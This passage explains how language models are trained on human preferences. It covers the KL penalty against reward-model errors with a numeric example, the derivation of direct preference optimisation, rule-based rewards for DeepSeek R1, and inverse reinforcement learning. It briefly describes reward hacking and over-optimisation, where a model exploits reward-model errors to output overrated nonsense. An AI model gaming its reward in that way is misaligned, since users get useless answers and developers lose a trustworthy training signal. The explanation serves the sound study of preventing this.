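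The penalty protects against errors in the reward model if κ is large enough. Suppose the reward model overrates a nonsensical answer by 10 points, and the starting model would produce that answer one time in a billion. With κ = 1, the answer's probability relative to ordinary answers grows by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, so it stays very rare. With κ = 0.1, the factor is e^100, and the model produces almost nothing else. In practice, training stops well before the optimum, so over-optimisation also depends on how long training runs.

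In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = κ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + κ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The difference depends only on the two language models, so the program can adjust π directly to predict the annotators' choices. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

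Developers still often begin by imitating demonstrations and then use either reinforcement learning or DPO, as Brown and colleagues noted in 2025. Learned rewards have become somewhat less common where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on mathematics and programming using rules that test whether the result is correct, partly because a learned reward would have been prone to reward hacking. DeepSeek still used reward models trained on preferences for more general requests, where no such test exists.

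Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations plays a smaller part. Joselowitz and colleagues used it to work out what reward had shaped a trained language model, and Baur and colleagues report that Cai and colleagues (2025) applied AVRIL to reward models for language. Other kinds of feedback, such as bad examples or stops, are not an established part of training language models. Brown and colleagues expect that LEOPARD could fine-tune language models, but they tested it only on robots and simple games.
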